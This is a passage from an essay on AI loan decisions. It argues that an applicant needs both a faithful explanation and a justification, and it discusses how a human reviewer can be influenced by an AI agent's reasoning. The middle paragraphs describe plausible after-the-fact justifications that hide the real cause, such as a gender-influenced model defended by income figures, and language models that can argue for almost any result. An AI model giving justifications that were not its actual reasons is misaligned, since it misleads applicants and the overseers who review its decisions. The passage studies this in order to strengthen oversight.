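In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) objects to the focus on how models work. He argues that developers designed technical explanations for their own use, and that a lender's customer who receives weights and scores learns nothing they can act on. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction" because the lender meets its duty of transparency in form but not in substance.

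Górski's alternative builds on a distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for it. The parties to a case expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the neurons that fired or the moods that passed during deliberation. A Polish court that relies on an expert must also do more than report that the expert has decided, and Górski holds banks that use credit scores to the same standard.

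To justify its decision to the loan applicant, the bank would have to answer both complaints. It would state whether it accepts the proof of the March payment and what follows from that. It would also explain whether "mitigating circumstances" in its instructions include a hospital stay and, if so, why the letter did not change the result. The applicant could then dispute the bank's interpretation, or argue that its policy breaks the law or the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to the bank's own standards, and a counterfactual assumes those standards.

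A justification written after a decision can conceal the actual reason for it. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes research on two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A lender could justify every decision of either model by citing income and taxes, and nobody could tell from the justifications which model the lender had used.

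Language models make this problem worse because they can produce a plausible argument for almost any result. Górski suggests that they could write the justifications. He concedes that the results may be only "seemingly convincing" and plans to support them with logical rules written by experts. Such rules could check whether an argument is valid under the bank's policy, but not whether it was the reason for the refusal.

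How much this matters depends on how much discretion the system had. If the 40% limit were absolute, a ratio of 45% would justify the refusal whatever influenced the agent. But the agent could consider mitigating circumstances, and in the invented tests it approved the application in more than half of the runs at 45% once the bank had removed the missed payments. The limit alone therefore cannot justify this refusal, and the applicant needs to know what else led to it.

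The person should therefore receive a justification in addition to a faithful explanation. Górski interprets the right to an explanation as covering both. American law and the CJEU's Austrian ruling both require the real reasons, so a lender could not satisfy them with a good argument that played no part in its decision.

### What a human reviewer needs

The loan officer now has to decide whether the applicant is right. The agent's written reasoning lists three missed payments, two of them explained, and a ratio of 45%. It is coherent and contains no sign of either mistake, so the officer needs material from outside it to check the applicant's claims.

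| Material | What the officer can check |
|---|---|
| The applicant's receipt and the bank's own ledger for March | Whether the payment arrived on time |
| The bank statements and the breakdown of the 900 euros | Whether every item is a debt |
| The hospital letter and the full lending policy | Which dates the stay covers, and whether the policy allows an exception |
| Results of repeat runs or other models, if the bank has them | Whether the case was close |

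The officer also needs the authority to approve the loan and enough time to examine the file.

The agent's reasoning can influence even a reviewer who has the right documents. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers and were paid for correct decisions. Each participant first judged a candidate alone, then saw a language model's recommendation and made a final decision. In the second half, participants also knew the candidate's rating for personality fit, which was the most important factor, and were told that the model did not have it.

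Participants agreed with the model in 77.3% of these decisions when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw longer reasoning. The extra knowledge improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by only 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the longer one.

A loan officer who has the receipt for March is in a similar position, because they hold a fact the agent lacked. The experiment suggests that the officer will use that fact, but somewhat less if they also read the agent's reasons. Making participants decide first did not remove this effect. However, the task was simplified, with three ratings per candidate, and the participants were not reviewing complaints.

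The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. If the bank requires a two-page memo to reverse a refusal but only one click to uphold it, officers will probably uphold too many refusals.

Other research suggests that people do not always rely too much on automated advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. All four used experts working on realistic tasks, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of over-reliance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also reports several studies in which people frequently overrode the system's recommendations. But an override does not necessarily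 correct a mistake. The review describes longer sentences for Black defendants as a possible sign that human bias caused some of the overrides.

Adding another explanation may not help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with AI advice. They agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without explanations about fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

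The bank might also ask a second language model to review the complaint. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by such reviewers on compliance tasks. Elaborate accounts of the procedure did not make the models miss errors, but made some of them confidently reject correct work. Such a reviewer might therefore reverse a sound refusal or approval because the record was elaborate.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to make human review more than a formality. Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, give written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have a manageable workload. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for assessing documents, implements the first by showing the AI's assessment only after the reviewer has completed their own. It then shows the two side by side with the relevant passages and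 policy clauses.

For the loan, the officer would first total the debts and count the missed payments from the original documents and the applicant's new evidence, without seeing the agent's figures. They would then compare their results with the agent's line by line. If the agent counted the transfer to the sister and the officer didn't, the 100-euro difference will be obvious, even though the applicant never complained about it.

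The bank should also check a sample of the refusals its officers uphold, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. It could give some of those files to a second officer who has not seen the agent's reasoning. If the second officer reverses many of the refusals, the first review probably adds little to the agent's decision.
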